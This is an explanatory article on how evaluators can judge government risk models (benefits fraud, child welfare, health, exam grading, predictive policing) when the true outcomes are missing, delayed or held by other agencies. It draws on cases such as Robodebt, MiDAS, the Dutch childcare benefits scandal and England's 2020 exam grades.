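# Evaluating public-sector AI when other agencies hold the outcome data

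## Why does an agency often not know whether its model was right?

A government risk model is a computer program that uses an agency's records about a person or case to estimate how likely some event is, such as a benefit claim being fraudulent, a child coming to harm, or a pupil leaving school without a diploma. Officials use the estimate to decide whom to investigate, help, treat or detain. Such models are common. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of the US population lives in places where judges consult one when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, and it describes others used in hospitals, schools and employment offices.

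An evaluator tests this kind of model by comparing its predictions with what happened afterwards, but the agency that runs it often has no record of those outcomes. A child-protection office does not keep hospital charts, a school loses track of pupils who move away, and a benefits office learns nothing more about a claim it paid without a check.

### From record to action

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs Britain's main state benefits, uses a typical predictive model to predict fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. New claimants can ask for an advance to cover them until their first payment. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the public record of the tool, the model uses claim data at the time of the request to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent. DWP trained it on the outcomes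 of earlier requests.

The agency then sets a threshold. Requests that score above it become flagged cases, and a DWP employee approves or declines each one without seeing the score or knowing that a model picked the case. Requests that score below the threshold and trigger no other fraud control go through automatically, usually on the same day, except for a random sample that DWP also sends to staff.

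Where staff or money is short, the threshold may simply be the point where the budget runs out. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) describe how agencies, commonly in emergency care, child welfare and schools, rank people by need or risk and serve them from the top of the list until resources run out. Such a threshold reflects how many cases the agency can handle, not how many true cases there are.

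### The confusion matrix

An evaluator judges a prediction against the outcome label, which is a recorded fact such as "the claim was fraudulent" or "the pupil graduated". Comparing the label with the model's flag places each case in one of the four cells of the confusion matrix.

Suppose a model flags 1,000 of 10,000 benefit claims. Investigators check all 1,000 and find that 700 are in order and 300 are wrong, meaning that the claimant was not entitled to the money. Suppose for now that somebody also checked the 9,000 unflagged claims and found 200 wrong ones.

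| | Claim wrong | Claim in order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 (true positives) | 700 (false positives) | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 200 (false negatives) | 8,800 (true negatives) | 9,000 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, 300 out of 1,000, or 30%. The false discovery rate is one minus precision, here 70%. Recall is the share of all true cases that the model flags, 300 out of 500, or 60%. The false positive rate is the share of cases with nothing wrong that the model flags, 700 out of 9,500, or about 7%. The base rate is the share of all cases that are true cases, 500 out of 10,000, or 5%.

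People often confuse the false discovery rate with the false positive rate. In the example, the 700 mistakenly flagged claims are 70% of all flagged claims (the false discovery rate) and 7% of all honest claims (the false positive rate). A critic of the model will tend to quote the larger figure and its owner the smaller, though both are correct.

A model can also flag many cases and still have poor recall. Liu and colleagues cite an outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which many hospitals use to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening condition. The model raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those who had sepsis, a recall of 33%. The testers could calculate recall because they also knew which patients without an alert had sepsis. A benefits office does not have comparable information about the claims it approved.

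### How the label goes missing

Often the label exists in another organization's files, even when it is as basic as whether a patient has died. In *Patient characteristics and health system encounters of decedents not marked deceased*, Sanz Vidorreta, Dudley and colleagues (2024) followed 11,698 seriously ill primary care patients at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) health system. The electronic health record listed 2,920 of them as dead. The researchers matched the rest against California's public death file by name, sex and date of birth and found another 676, so the health system had missed 19% of the deaths. Staff reviewed the charts of 71 of the 676 and found nobody alive.

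The main reason is that many people die outside hospital, and no routine process reports their deaths to the clinic. If UCLA had been running a model to predict which patients would die, it would have counted the 676 patients whose deaths it had not recorded as survivors, and every correct warning about them as a false alarm. The errors would also have been uneven, because these patients were older and lived in more socially vulnerable neighbourhoods than those whose deaths were recorded.

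Obtaining another agency's records helps less than one might expect. *Concordance of Death Information Between Two Health Systems Serving the Same Region* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) linked the records of 904,581 patients who appeared in both systems and added the federal government's Death Master File. Together the three sources listed 19,691 deaths, but all three agreed on only 209. Without a complete list of deaths, the study could not estimate how many were missing from all three sources.

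Sometimes the law keeps an agency from using the outcome data. California also keeps a fuller death file with Social Security numbers, which make matching far more reliable than names do. When the UCLA team did its work, state law let financial institutions and bodies that fight crime and fraud use that file, but not hospitals. Since 1 January 2025, health plans, insurers, physician groups and hospitals have been able to apply for access, according to the California Department of Public Health's *Research and Analytics Branch*. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets them use the file only to verify a death, so that their records are accurate for patient care, reporting and quality improvement. Wang and colleagues note that the federal National Death Index is available only for research, so a hospital can't use it for routine checks on a model it uses every day.

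Other labels come late. A prediction of someone's ten-year risk of heart disease takes ten years to check, as *Bridging the Gap* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, 2023) points out. A model that scores twelve-year-olds for the risk of dropping out gets its first labels five or six years later. The wait also gives the agency time to change the outcome. If a flagged pupil gets a tutor and then graduates, the label makes the flag look like a mistake, even though the pupil might have dropped out without the tutor. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues describe the same problem with job-seekers, where people who used to get priority support look less at risk in the data than they would be without it.

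In some cases, nobody has ever looked for the outcome. A successful fraud looks like an ordinary payment, so the UK government's *Fraud Loss Measurement Framework* treats fraud as hidden until somebody searches for it, and asks public bodies to test a representative sample of transactions. DWP's most senior official conceded in a letter to Parliament's spending watchdog (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*) that the department ran no formal programme of random enquiries into advances and so could not give precise figures for the share that were fraudulent. The department instead inferred from its wider fraud statistics that it lost between £0 and £60 million in 2024–25, or up to about 7.5% of the £0.8 billion it paid out in advances that year.

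DWP uses a random sample of low-scoring requests to watch for false negatives. *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP's fairness assessment of the tool, reports the result as a ratio, with flagged requests turning out to be fraudulent 2.9 times as often as requests in the comparison sample. This is decent evidence that the model does better than chance, but nobody can work out from the ratio alone how many fraudulent requests it missed.

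How far away the label lies depends on the service.

| Service | Decision | True outcome | Who holds the record | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Pay, refuse or investigate a claim | Whether the claimant was entitled to the money | The benefits agency for claims it investigated; for the rest, usually nobody | Days for a claim that staff review before payment; no date for the others |
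| Schooling | Give a pupil extra support | Whether the pupil graduates | The pupil's last school or the education department | Years, until the expected graduation date |
| Health | Treat, monitor or plan end-of-life care | Whether the patient falls ill or dies within the predicted period | Other hospitals; the death registry | The predicted period, up to ten years, plus the registry's own lag |
| Policing and courts | Send patrols; release or detain a defendant | Whether an offence took place; whether the defendant came to court | Courts for missed hearings; police for reported offences and arrests; nobody for unreported offences | Until trial for missed hearings; no date for offences that nobody reports |

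Policing is the hardest of these cases. A court knows for certain whether a defendant turned up, but it may not know whether he committed an offence in the meantime, because the police know only of offences that someone reported or an officer saw. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail, the defendant can neither miss court nor commit an offence outside, so no one can learn whether the prediction about him was right.

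### What an agency can compute from its own files

If nobody examined the 9,000 unflagged claims, the agency has only the top row of the matrix, 300 and 700. Statisticians call these selective labels, because they exist only for the cases the agency chose to act on.

The agency can still calculate precision, because both of the numbers it needs are in the top row. But the result is only as accurate as the investigators' verdicts. DWP counts a flagged request as a correct referral if an official refuses to pay it, so an official who turns away an honest claimant raises the model's measured precision. The figure also covers only the cases that staff have investigated. If investigators reach 400 of the 1,000 flagged claims and start with the highest scores, the precision they measure will probably be higher than the precision among the other 600.

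Recall does not survive. Its denominator is all the wrong claims, including those the model missed, and the agency has no count of them. Here are the same 1,000 flags under three different assumptions about the claims that nobody examined:

| Wrong claims among the 9,000 unflagged | Precision | Base rate | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 3% | 100% | 7.2% |
| 200 | 30% | 5% | 60% | 7.4% |
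| 1,200 | 30% | 15% | 20% | 8.2% |

The model might catch every wrong claim or one in five, and the agency's files would look identical. They do fix one thing, the product of recall and base rate:

precision × share of cases flagged = recall × base rate

Both sides equal the share of all claims that are flagged and fraudulent, which in the example is 0.30 × 0.10, or 3%. Recall is therefore 3% divided by the base rate, so an agency that does not know how common fraud is cannot know what share of it the model finds.

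The same arithmetic works, roughly, for DWP. According to Schofield, staff refused around 7,000 flagged requests over three years. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, converted that to about 2,300 a year, less than 0.2% of the 1.4 million advances paid in 2024–25, or about one in 600. The model would be catching about a sixth of the fraud if one request in 100 were fraudulent, and about five sixths if one in 500 were. A range of nothing to £60 million is far too wide to show which rate is right.

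The agency also cannot calculate the false positive rate exactly, because it has not counted all the claims that are in order, which form the denominator. But the rate changed little in the table, from 7.2% to 8.2%, because most claims are in order on any plausible assumption. Where wrong cases are rare, an agency can estimate its false positive rate fairly closely without examining any unflagged cases.

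DWP's assessment found that the model flagged requests from non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as requests from UK nationals, while staff upheld nearly the same share of the flags in both groups. If fraud is rare in both groups, these findings mean that an honest non-UK national was more than twice as likely to be flagged as an honest UK national. DWP judged it reasonable to keep using the model and said it would retrain the model to reduce the disparities.

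## What went wrong when governments relied on systems they had not checked?

DWP at least has a member of staff review each case its model flags before refusing it. Australia and Michigan sent people debt notices and fraud penalties that no official had looked at. The Netherlands ran a risk model for years before anyone outside the agency examined it, and England issued grades for exams that students had not taken.

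### Robodebt

"Robodebt" is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) used to try to recover overpaid benefits. Services Australia, the department's successor, dates the pilot to early 2015 and lists several official names under which the scheme ran until late 2019.

People on benefits reported their earnings to DHS every fortnight, while employers reported each worker's pay to the tax office as a yearly total. DHS compared the two. If they differed and the recipient did not explain why, DHS averaged the yearly figure across the fortnights and recalculated the benefit from that average. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that the law required DHS to use the person's actual earnings in each fortnight. Recipients had to disprove any debt calculated from the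 average, often with old payslips and bank statements.

In a simplified, invented example, a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and claims nothing. She then loses her job, claims the benefit from January to June and truthfully reports no earnings. Her employer reports A$26,000 to the tax office, an average of A$1,000 over the year's 26 fortnights.

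| Each fortnight from January to June | Actual | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the averaged figures produce a debt of A$5,850. She owes nothing.

Now suppose a second woman earns A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, claims from January to June and hides her wages. She really does owe A$5,850. The tax office has the same A$26,000 income on record for both women, and DHS has paid them the same amount, so DHS can distinguish the two cases by checking their employers' payroll records but not by comparing its own files with the tax office's.

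Averaging gives the right answer for someone with steady pay. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later public inquiry, argued in Austaxpolicy that people who work irregular hours rarely fit that description. The method suits students particularly badly because the academic year straddles two tax years. Both groups tend to need benefits for part of a year, so the method was least reliable for many of the people it was applied to.

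Before Robodebt, DHS collected the missing evidence. Each year its officers selected the roughly 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies, contacted the recipients and, if that did not settle the matter, required employers to supply detailed pay information. The new scheme started from 866,857 possible overpayments over three financial years, according to a passage of the inquiry's report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, an association of independent contractors. At the old pace, DHS would have needed 43 years to work through them. It saved that labour by no longer collecting the pay information that showed whether an overpayment had occurred.

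*Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA, recounts that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going until November 2019. From 2017 on, members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals set aside averaged debts for some claimants, but the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and DHS did not appeal to a level that would have. A Federal Court case brought by a claimant, Deanna Amato, finally stopped the scheme. In that case, the government conceded that averaged income alone could not support her debt.

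The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, began in August 2022 and reported in July 2023. It concluded that the scheme had produced inaccurate results and was unlawful. In the preface, printed in the Tasmanian Times (2023), commissioner Catherine Holmes called income averaging "patently unreliable" when used without other evidence.

*Failing Our Youngest* (Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara, 2024), a study of a Danish child-protection tool, puts the unlawful debts at A$1.8 billion. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it counted about 433,000 people with such debts, and about 381,000 of them had paid A$751 million. The government refunded that money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. After the inquiry the claimants went back to court, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another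 A$475 million, subject to court approval.

### MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, has handled the state's unemployment insurance claims since October 2013. It compared claimants' statements with employers' reports and, where the two conflicted, sent the claimant a questionnaire. In a reply to state auditors, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) said the questionnaire was meant to resolve the conflict and any "potential intentional misrepresentation".

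In its first two years, MiDAS could also make fraud findings on its own. If a claimant did not answer a questionnaire within about ten days, the system recorded fraud, and the claimant owed the benefit back plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. MiDAS also spread an employer's quarterly wage figure evenly over the weeks of the quarter, so it could make the same averaging mistake as Robodebt over a shorter period.

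Checking a fraud finding required knowing the claimant's pay in each week and whether the claimant had lied on purpose. The employer knew the pay, but no database records intent, so someone has to ask the claimant and judge the answer. When claimants did not reply, MiDAS found that they had lied on purpose.

The first numbers came from appeals. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), a trade report, says the state auditor found in February 2016 that only 8% of appeals against fraud findings had ended with the finding upheld. Appeal results could not give the system's error rate, because people who know they are innocent are more likely to appeal, which makes the rate look higher. The auditor also found that the agency had not properly notified many of the accused in 2014, so they could not appeal in time, and nobody knew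 how their cases would have ended.

Only a review of the findings themselves could settle the question. MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the agency had re-examined some of them and found 93% wrong. This first batch contained 22,427 findings that the computer had made alone, of which 20,965 did not hold up, so the precision of the fully automatic findings was about 7%. The appeals had suggested almost the same error rate, but nobody could have known before the review that it was accurate.

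In May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's press notice *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) described work on about 28,000 further cases from the same years. The agency had reversed 47.5% of those reviewed so far that year, a smaller share than in the first group. The most likely reason is that staff had taken some part in the second group of decisions. If so, human involvement considerably reduced the error rate, but nearly half of the accusations reviewed were still wrong.

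Neither review measured recall, because the agency re-examined only people it had already accused. There is some evidence that MiDAS missed cases in a later period. In its 2023 reply, the agency explained that MiDAS was not programmed to decide whether claimants had intentionally misrepresented their eligibility for Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, the emergency programme of 2020, even when they had sent in false documents.

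The state took tax refunds and part of their wages from the people it accused, and the agency had to repay what it had taken on findings it reversed. In July 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that claimants who sued could seek damages for violations of their right to a fair process, and that October the state agreed to pay $20 million. As in Australia, the settlement came years after the harm, as the last of the disputed findings dated from 2015.

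### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

About 583,000 Dutch households were receiving a benefit towards childcare costs when the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the country's data protection authority, investigated how the tax administration handled it. The responsible office, Toeslagen, paid the benefit in advance and reclaimed the money if it later decided that a family had not qualified.

Toeslagen used a risk classification model for this benefit and for rent benefit. The model scored new applications and changes to existing ones, and staff manually reviewed those with high scores. Its developers had trained it on earlier applications that the office had judged correct or incorrect. A high score therefore indicated only that an application probably contained an error, whereas MiDAS made findings of fraud.

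Whether a family qualified depended on whether a child had attended a registered childcare provider for the hours claimed and whether the parents had paid their share of the fee. Providers and parents held the records, and staff asked parents for them. But Toeslagen applied the rules so strictly that a missing signature or a small unpaid part of the fee could cost a family the whole year's benefit. The office's verdict of "incorrect" therefore covered honest parents with incomplete paperwork as well as people who had cheated. A model trained and tested on such verdicts could score well even if it was poor at identifying fraud.

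Nationality entered the model through two indicators. One was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the other was how long the applicant had held a citizen service number, the identifier that everyone registered in the country receives. Someone who immigrated as an adult has had the number for fewer years than someone of the same age born there, so the second indicator carried part of the same information as the first. Ministers' early letters to parliament about the model did not discuss the second indicator.

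The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the office had no lawful basis for using applicants' nationality in the model from at least March 2016 to October 2018. It fined the finance minister €2.75 million for this, for keeping Dutch citizens' dual nationalities on file until June 2020, and for using nationality to look for organised fraud.

Those hunts did much of the damage. Staff investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, stopped their payments and demanded that they repay years of benefits. Hansen and colleagues report that more than 26,000 families, mostly from poorer backgrounds, were wrongly accused. That figure covers the whole scandal rather than the model's false positives alone, because many of these families came under suspicion in other ways.

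The errors came to light without an accuracy test. Parents and their lawyers fought individual cases, and the National Ombudsman criticised the office's treatment of one group of families in 2017. Journalists and members of parliament pursued the matter until a parliamentary committee reported in December 2020. The government resigned the following month.

Toeslagen abandoned the model for reasons that had little to do with its predictions. It stopped using the model in November 2019 because it needed the staff to handle a growing number of objections and complaints. Managers shut the model down for good in July 2020 because it did not meet the requirements of European data protection law. They adopted the privacy assessment that the law demanded in March 2021, after the model had been shut down. In December 2021 the ministry promised parliament an analysis of whom the model had sent for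 manual review between 2014 and 2019.

The state pays each recognised victim of the scandal at least €30,000, and in 2026 it was still processing claims for larger losses. A later inquiry into the model left the government to decide whether people should be entitled to a payment because the model had selected them.

### England's exam grades of 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus. It asked Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, to arrange for students to get the grades they would most likely have achieved. This time no agency held the outcome data, because the exams never took place.

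Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes how schools sent in a grade for each student in each subject and ranked their students from strongest to weakest. The teachers' grades were generous. In A levels, the exams that decide university entry, they would have raised the share of grades at A or above from 25.2% in 2019 to 37.7%. Ofqual therefore largely set the teachers' grades aside. It took each school's results in the subject over the past three years, adjusted them for how the new students' earlier exam results compared with their predecessors', and assigned the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

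Ofqual gave the example of a school where 89 students took a subject from 2017 to 2019. Six got the top grade, A*, and four failed to get any grade. If 30 students of the same ability entered in 2020, the method would give the school about two A* grades and one ungraded result. The ungraded result would go to the lowest-ranked student, even if the teacher thought everyone would pass.

Past results are a weak guide for small groups, so the method gave more weight to the teachers' generous grades for these groups, and the smallest groups received those grades unchanged. The share of A levels at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points in independent schools and by 0.3 points in sixth-form and further education colleges. Ofqual noted that changes differ between types of school in any year, but the method probably explains part of the gap because it favoured schools that can afford small classes.

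#### The test on 2019

To choose a method, Ofqual and the exam boards had 11 candidates predict the 2019 students' grades using data from earlier years, then counted how often the predictions matched the real grades. The chosen method was among the best in every subject they compared. When Ofqual excluded schools with fewer than ten entrants, the chosen method put more than 90% of students within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. Ofqual judged its rate of exact matches to be similar to the rate at which ordinary examiners give the same grade as a senior examiner.

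This was a proper test on data that the method had not used, with one large exception. Ofqual had no teachers' rankings for 2019, so it ranked students by their marks in that year's exams. The test therefore took the order of the students from the outcome it was meant to predict. In 2020 the order came from teachers, whose mistakes could only lower the accuracy. Ofqual acknowledged that its figures assumed correct rankings.

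The test also could not cover the special treatment of small groups, because schools had not submitted comparable grades in 2019. Ofqual conceded that it had no suitable data for checking approaches that relied on teachers' grades.

The measure also counted a prediction of B as accurate "within one grade" for a student who would have got an A, though that error may lose her a university place. Ofqual found that as many schools were predicted too high as too low, and that there was very little bias against disadvantaged groups. These findings matter to a regulator that wants the national results to be right, but they do not help an outstanding student at a school where nobody has recently had an A*, because the school's history leaves few or no A* grades to hand out.

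#### The results and the reversal

Students received their A-level results on 13 August 2020. The method had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, or about 281,000, including some 25,000 by two grades or more. Ofqual pointed out that 96.4% of the final grades were within one grade of the teacher's. That figure measures agreement between two estimates, so it doesn't show how close either was to the grade the student would have earned in the exam.

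Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reported adjustments of similar size across social groups, although many people believed that the method had penalised poorer students. It had cut better-off students' grades more at A and A*, and poorer students' grades more at lower grades. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) accepted that attainment gaps had not widened, but criticised the lack of human review of individual results before release. Ofqual had relied on appeals to catch the odd cases, which the statistics regulator thought Ofqual could have predicted.

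The government withdrew the calculated grades after four days. The Royal Statistical Society (RSS), which had asked for the statistics regulator's review, wrote that Ofqual had dropped the method because of "significant inconsistencies" in the results. According to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), students received the teacher's grade or the calculated grade, whichever was higher. Those grades still stand in 2026, but the change came too late for some students, whose first-choice universities had already filled their places.

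It is still unknown whether the replacement grades were more accurate. Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* found that teachers' grades followed students' earlier results slightly more closely than exam grades do in a normal year. Teachers may have left out the luck that affects every exam, or they may have relied too heavily on past results and overlooked students who had improved. Only the exam results could have shown which explanation was right.

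### What the four have in common

| Case | Type of system | Fact that would have shown an error | Who held it | In use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Arithmetic | Pay in each fortnight | Employers | 2015–2019 |
| MiDAS | Fixed rules | Weekly pay; the claimant's intent | Employers; the claimant | 2013–2015, for automatic findings |
| Dutch benefits | Model trained on past cases | Childcare used and paid for | Providers and parents | 2013–2019 |
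| England's grades | Statistical procedure | The exam result | Nobody | Four days in August 2020 |

Only the Dutch system used machine learning, so a ban on learned models would have left the other three in place. A clerk with a calculator could have done Robodebt's calculations. The fault was more obvious in Australia and Michigan, where agencies acted on hundreds of thousands of results in total without checking a sample against the facts. A small sample would have been enough. If 93% of findings are wrong, the chance that at least half of twenty randomly chosen files would be correct is less than one in a million. Machine-learning systems can be checked too. Amsterdam checked its own welfare model before dropping it.

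The Dutch and English cases fit this account less well. Dutch staff did examine the cases that the model picked, but usable labels would have had to come from someone outside Toeslagen who was less strict about what counted as an error. Ofqual ran nearly the only test it could, but it mistakenly relied on a result about students on average when it had to grade each student.

Accuracy alone would not have made these systems lawful. Australian law required the use of actual fortnightly earnings, so a debt calculated from an average had no legal basis even when the amount was correct. A Dutch model that predicted errors perfectly would still have needed a lawful reason to treat citizens and foreigners differently.

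The time it took to discover the errors also varied, from days to years, and the quality of the systems does not explain the difference. English students all got their results on the same morning, and schools could compare each calculated grade with the one the teacher had submitted. Robodebt letters reached people separately, and recipients who had not kept their payslips had only the department's figure to go by.

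## What do agencies measure instead of the true outcome?

Toeslagen did not know which parents had cheated, so it trained its model on its own staff's verdicts. Other agencies similarly use an event recorded in their files as the label, expecting it to correlate with the outcome they care about. Such an event is called a substitute outcome, or proxy.

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses to screen reports of child maltreatment, predicts foster placement. Some judges consult tools that predict arrest, some hospitals use software that predicts cost, and DWP counts a refused advance as a correct flag. Each of these substitutes misses some true cases and includes some false ones.

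| What the agency wants to know | What it records | True cases outside the record | False cases in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a child suffered abuse | Foster placement | Abuse that nobody reports, or that ends without removal | Children removed for another reason, such as a parent's illness |
| Whether someone committed an offence | Arrest | Offences that nobody reports or solves | Arrests of innocent people |
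| How ill a patient is | Cost of care | Sick people who get little treatment | Costly treatment of people in fair health |
| Whether a claim was fraudulent | A caseworker's refusal | Frauds that looked convincing | Honest claimants with poor paperwork |

These errors usually affect some people more than others, a problem researchers call label bias. If they affected everyone equally, they would make the model's predictions less precise without favouring anyone.

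### From the true rate to the recorded rate

A short formula links the rate in the record to the rate in the world:

p* = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Here p is the true rate and p* is the recorded rate. Se, the sensitivity, is the share of true cases that are recorded. Sp, the specificity, is the share of non-cases that are not recorded. The first product is the share of people correctly recorded as cases, and the second is the share falsely recorded as cases.

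Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have a true case rate of 10%, or 100 cases. Officials detect 60% of the cases in group A and 30% in group B, with no false records, so the recorded rates are 6% and 3%. A model that predicts the record perfectly will rate group A as twice as risky as group B, although their true rates are the same.

The agency can't discover this by testing the model against its own files, because the test uses the same skewed label. If the model flags exactly the 90 people in the record, its measured recall is 100%, but its real recall is 45% (60% in group A and 30% in group B).

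False entries can make a record look more accurate than it is. If officials also wrongly record 5% of the people who did not have the outcome, the recorded rates become 10.5% and 7.5%. Group A's rate is then almost correct, even though 45 of its 105 entries are false. So a recorded total that agrees with a survey is weak evidence that the record contains the right people.

Anyone who knew Se and Sp could solve the formula for p, but an agency can learn Se only by finding the cases its record missed.

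A model's input data can be as uneven as its outcome label. Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, studied models that use medical claims from America's public insurance programmes. If a privately insured parent spends time in a psychiatric ward, the public data show zero stays, the same as for a parent who was never admitted. In tests on real data, such gaps usually widened the differences between groups in how often the model selected people. Better outcome labels would not fix this, because the gaps are in the predictors.

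### Health care costs as a measure of illness

The best-known example of label bias comes from American hospitals, which use commercial software to choose patients with complex needs for programmes of extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, which scored patients by how much their care was likely to cost.

The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large teaching hospital, then compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above a set threshold. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more signs of uncontrolled illness than White patients at the same score.

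The software predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients, so testing it against cost, its own label, would have shown no problem. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, who had better access to care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

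The researchers then worked with the manufacturer, which found the same pattern in its national data. A new label that combined cost with a measure of health reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. The hospital already had the data for this label in its own files, but a child-protection office that wanted to predict actual abuse instead of foster placement would have no such data.

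### When more data make a model worse

When an agency has a poor label, giving the model more predictors can make its predictions of the true outcome worse, as *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proved.

Two men of the same age might each have three arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed district. Police there arrest people for a larger share of their offences, so his three arrests probably represent fewer offences than the other man's. If the district itself has little effect on how people behave, he is less likely than the other man to offend again. He is still more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests will use his address to raise his score, which improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime.

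In general, a predictor does harm when, among people who are alike on the other predictors, it rises with the substitute outcome and falls with the true one, or the reverse. The proof rests on an equation for how much the new predictor adds to the model's average squared error, measured against the true outcome:

added error = S − 2C

S is the average squared change that the new predictor makes to the predictions, so it is never negative. C is the average covariance between the new predictions and the true outcome among people who are alike on the old predictors. If C is zero or negative, the model gets worse, and even a positive C helps only if it exceeds half of S. If the label differs from the truth only by random noise, C equals S and extra predictors never hurt. The usual advice to include every predictor assumes this case.

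The researchers tried this on 25,918 felony arrests in one large American county. They had data on later arrests but had to simulate later offences, because nobody knows who committed them. One model used age and past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. The smaller model predicted offences better when the researchers assumed that people arrested in those areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record. The larger model did better when they assumed that these people were more likely to reoffend, by a large enough margin. It's impossible to tell from the county's data which assumption is right.

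The health data that Obermeyer's team released allowed a firmer test because they include later illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 predictors and one with 128 that left out past spending and demographic details. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model picked more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients. A disease count still depends on doctors making each diagnosis, but it is a much closer measure of illness than spending is.

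One practical recommendation is to collect the true outcome for some cases, even if there are too few to train a model on. Agencies can still use a small set to identify which predictors to leave out.

### Predicted crimes and reported crimes

Police use place-based prediction software to predict where crime is likely. The best-known product, PredPol (later renamed Geolitica), assigns each place a background crime rate and raises it temporarily after each recorded incident, much as earthquake models do for aftershocks. Anyone with the predictions and the later crime reports can compare them.

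The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) compares predictions with crime reports in Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000. The reporters had found the predictions on an unsecured server and got the crime reports through a public records request. They also needed to know where officers had gone, because if an officer visits a predicted spot and nothing happens, the prediction may have been wrong or the officer may have deterred a crime. Of the 38 police departments they asked, only Plainfield supplied enough patrol data, and its officers had hardly used the software.

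Each prediction named a type of crime, a shift of just under 12 hours and a box about 500 feet square. The reporters dropped the 129 predictions where an officer had turned up, enlarged the boxes to 600 feet to be generous, and looked for a reported crime matching the predicted type, place and time.

| Plainfield, 25 February to 18 December 2018 | Predictions | Predictions that came true | Reported crimes | Reported crimes that a prediction matched |
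|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery and aggravated assault | 5,722 | 0.6% | 139 | 20 (14%) |
| Burglary | 10,141 | 0.1% | 116 | 8 (7%) |
| All predicted types | 23,631 | Under 0.5% | 336 | 34 (10%) |

The headline of The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) is based on the third column, which is a harsh measure because the software made about 70 predictions for every reported crime. Even if it had matched each crime with one prediction, only 1.4% of its predictions would have come true. Recall, in the last column, is a fairer measure, but 10% is still poor.

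How poor the software's performance is depends on what an officer could do without it. The reporters cite a study of Seattle in which half of all reported incidents occurred on 4.5% of the city's blocks, and a police chief in Illinois who wrote that her officers' own predictions resembled the software's. They did not test the software against a simple list of Plainfield's trouble spots, which would have been more useful to a police department deciding whether to pay for it.

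Plainfield is one small city, but evidence from elsewhere is not much more favourable. *Crime prediction for more agile policing in cities*, a case study from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), lists a London evaluation that rated the accuracy of burglary forecasts "very low" to "low". It also lists a randomised trial in Los Angeles that found that crime fell by 7.4% on average, and notes that PredPol's founders ran the trial.

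#### How patrols make the record

All these comparisons use reported crime, which is a substitute for the true outcome. A 2019 federal report found that 41% of victims of violent crime had told the police, and reporting rates differ between groups. If a burglary happens where the software predicted one but the victim doesn't report it, the evaluator counts the prediction as a false alarm.

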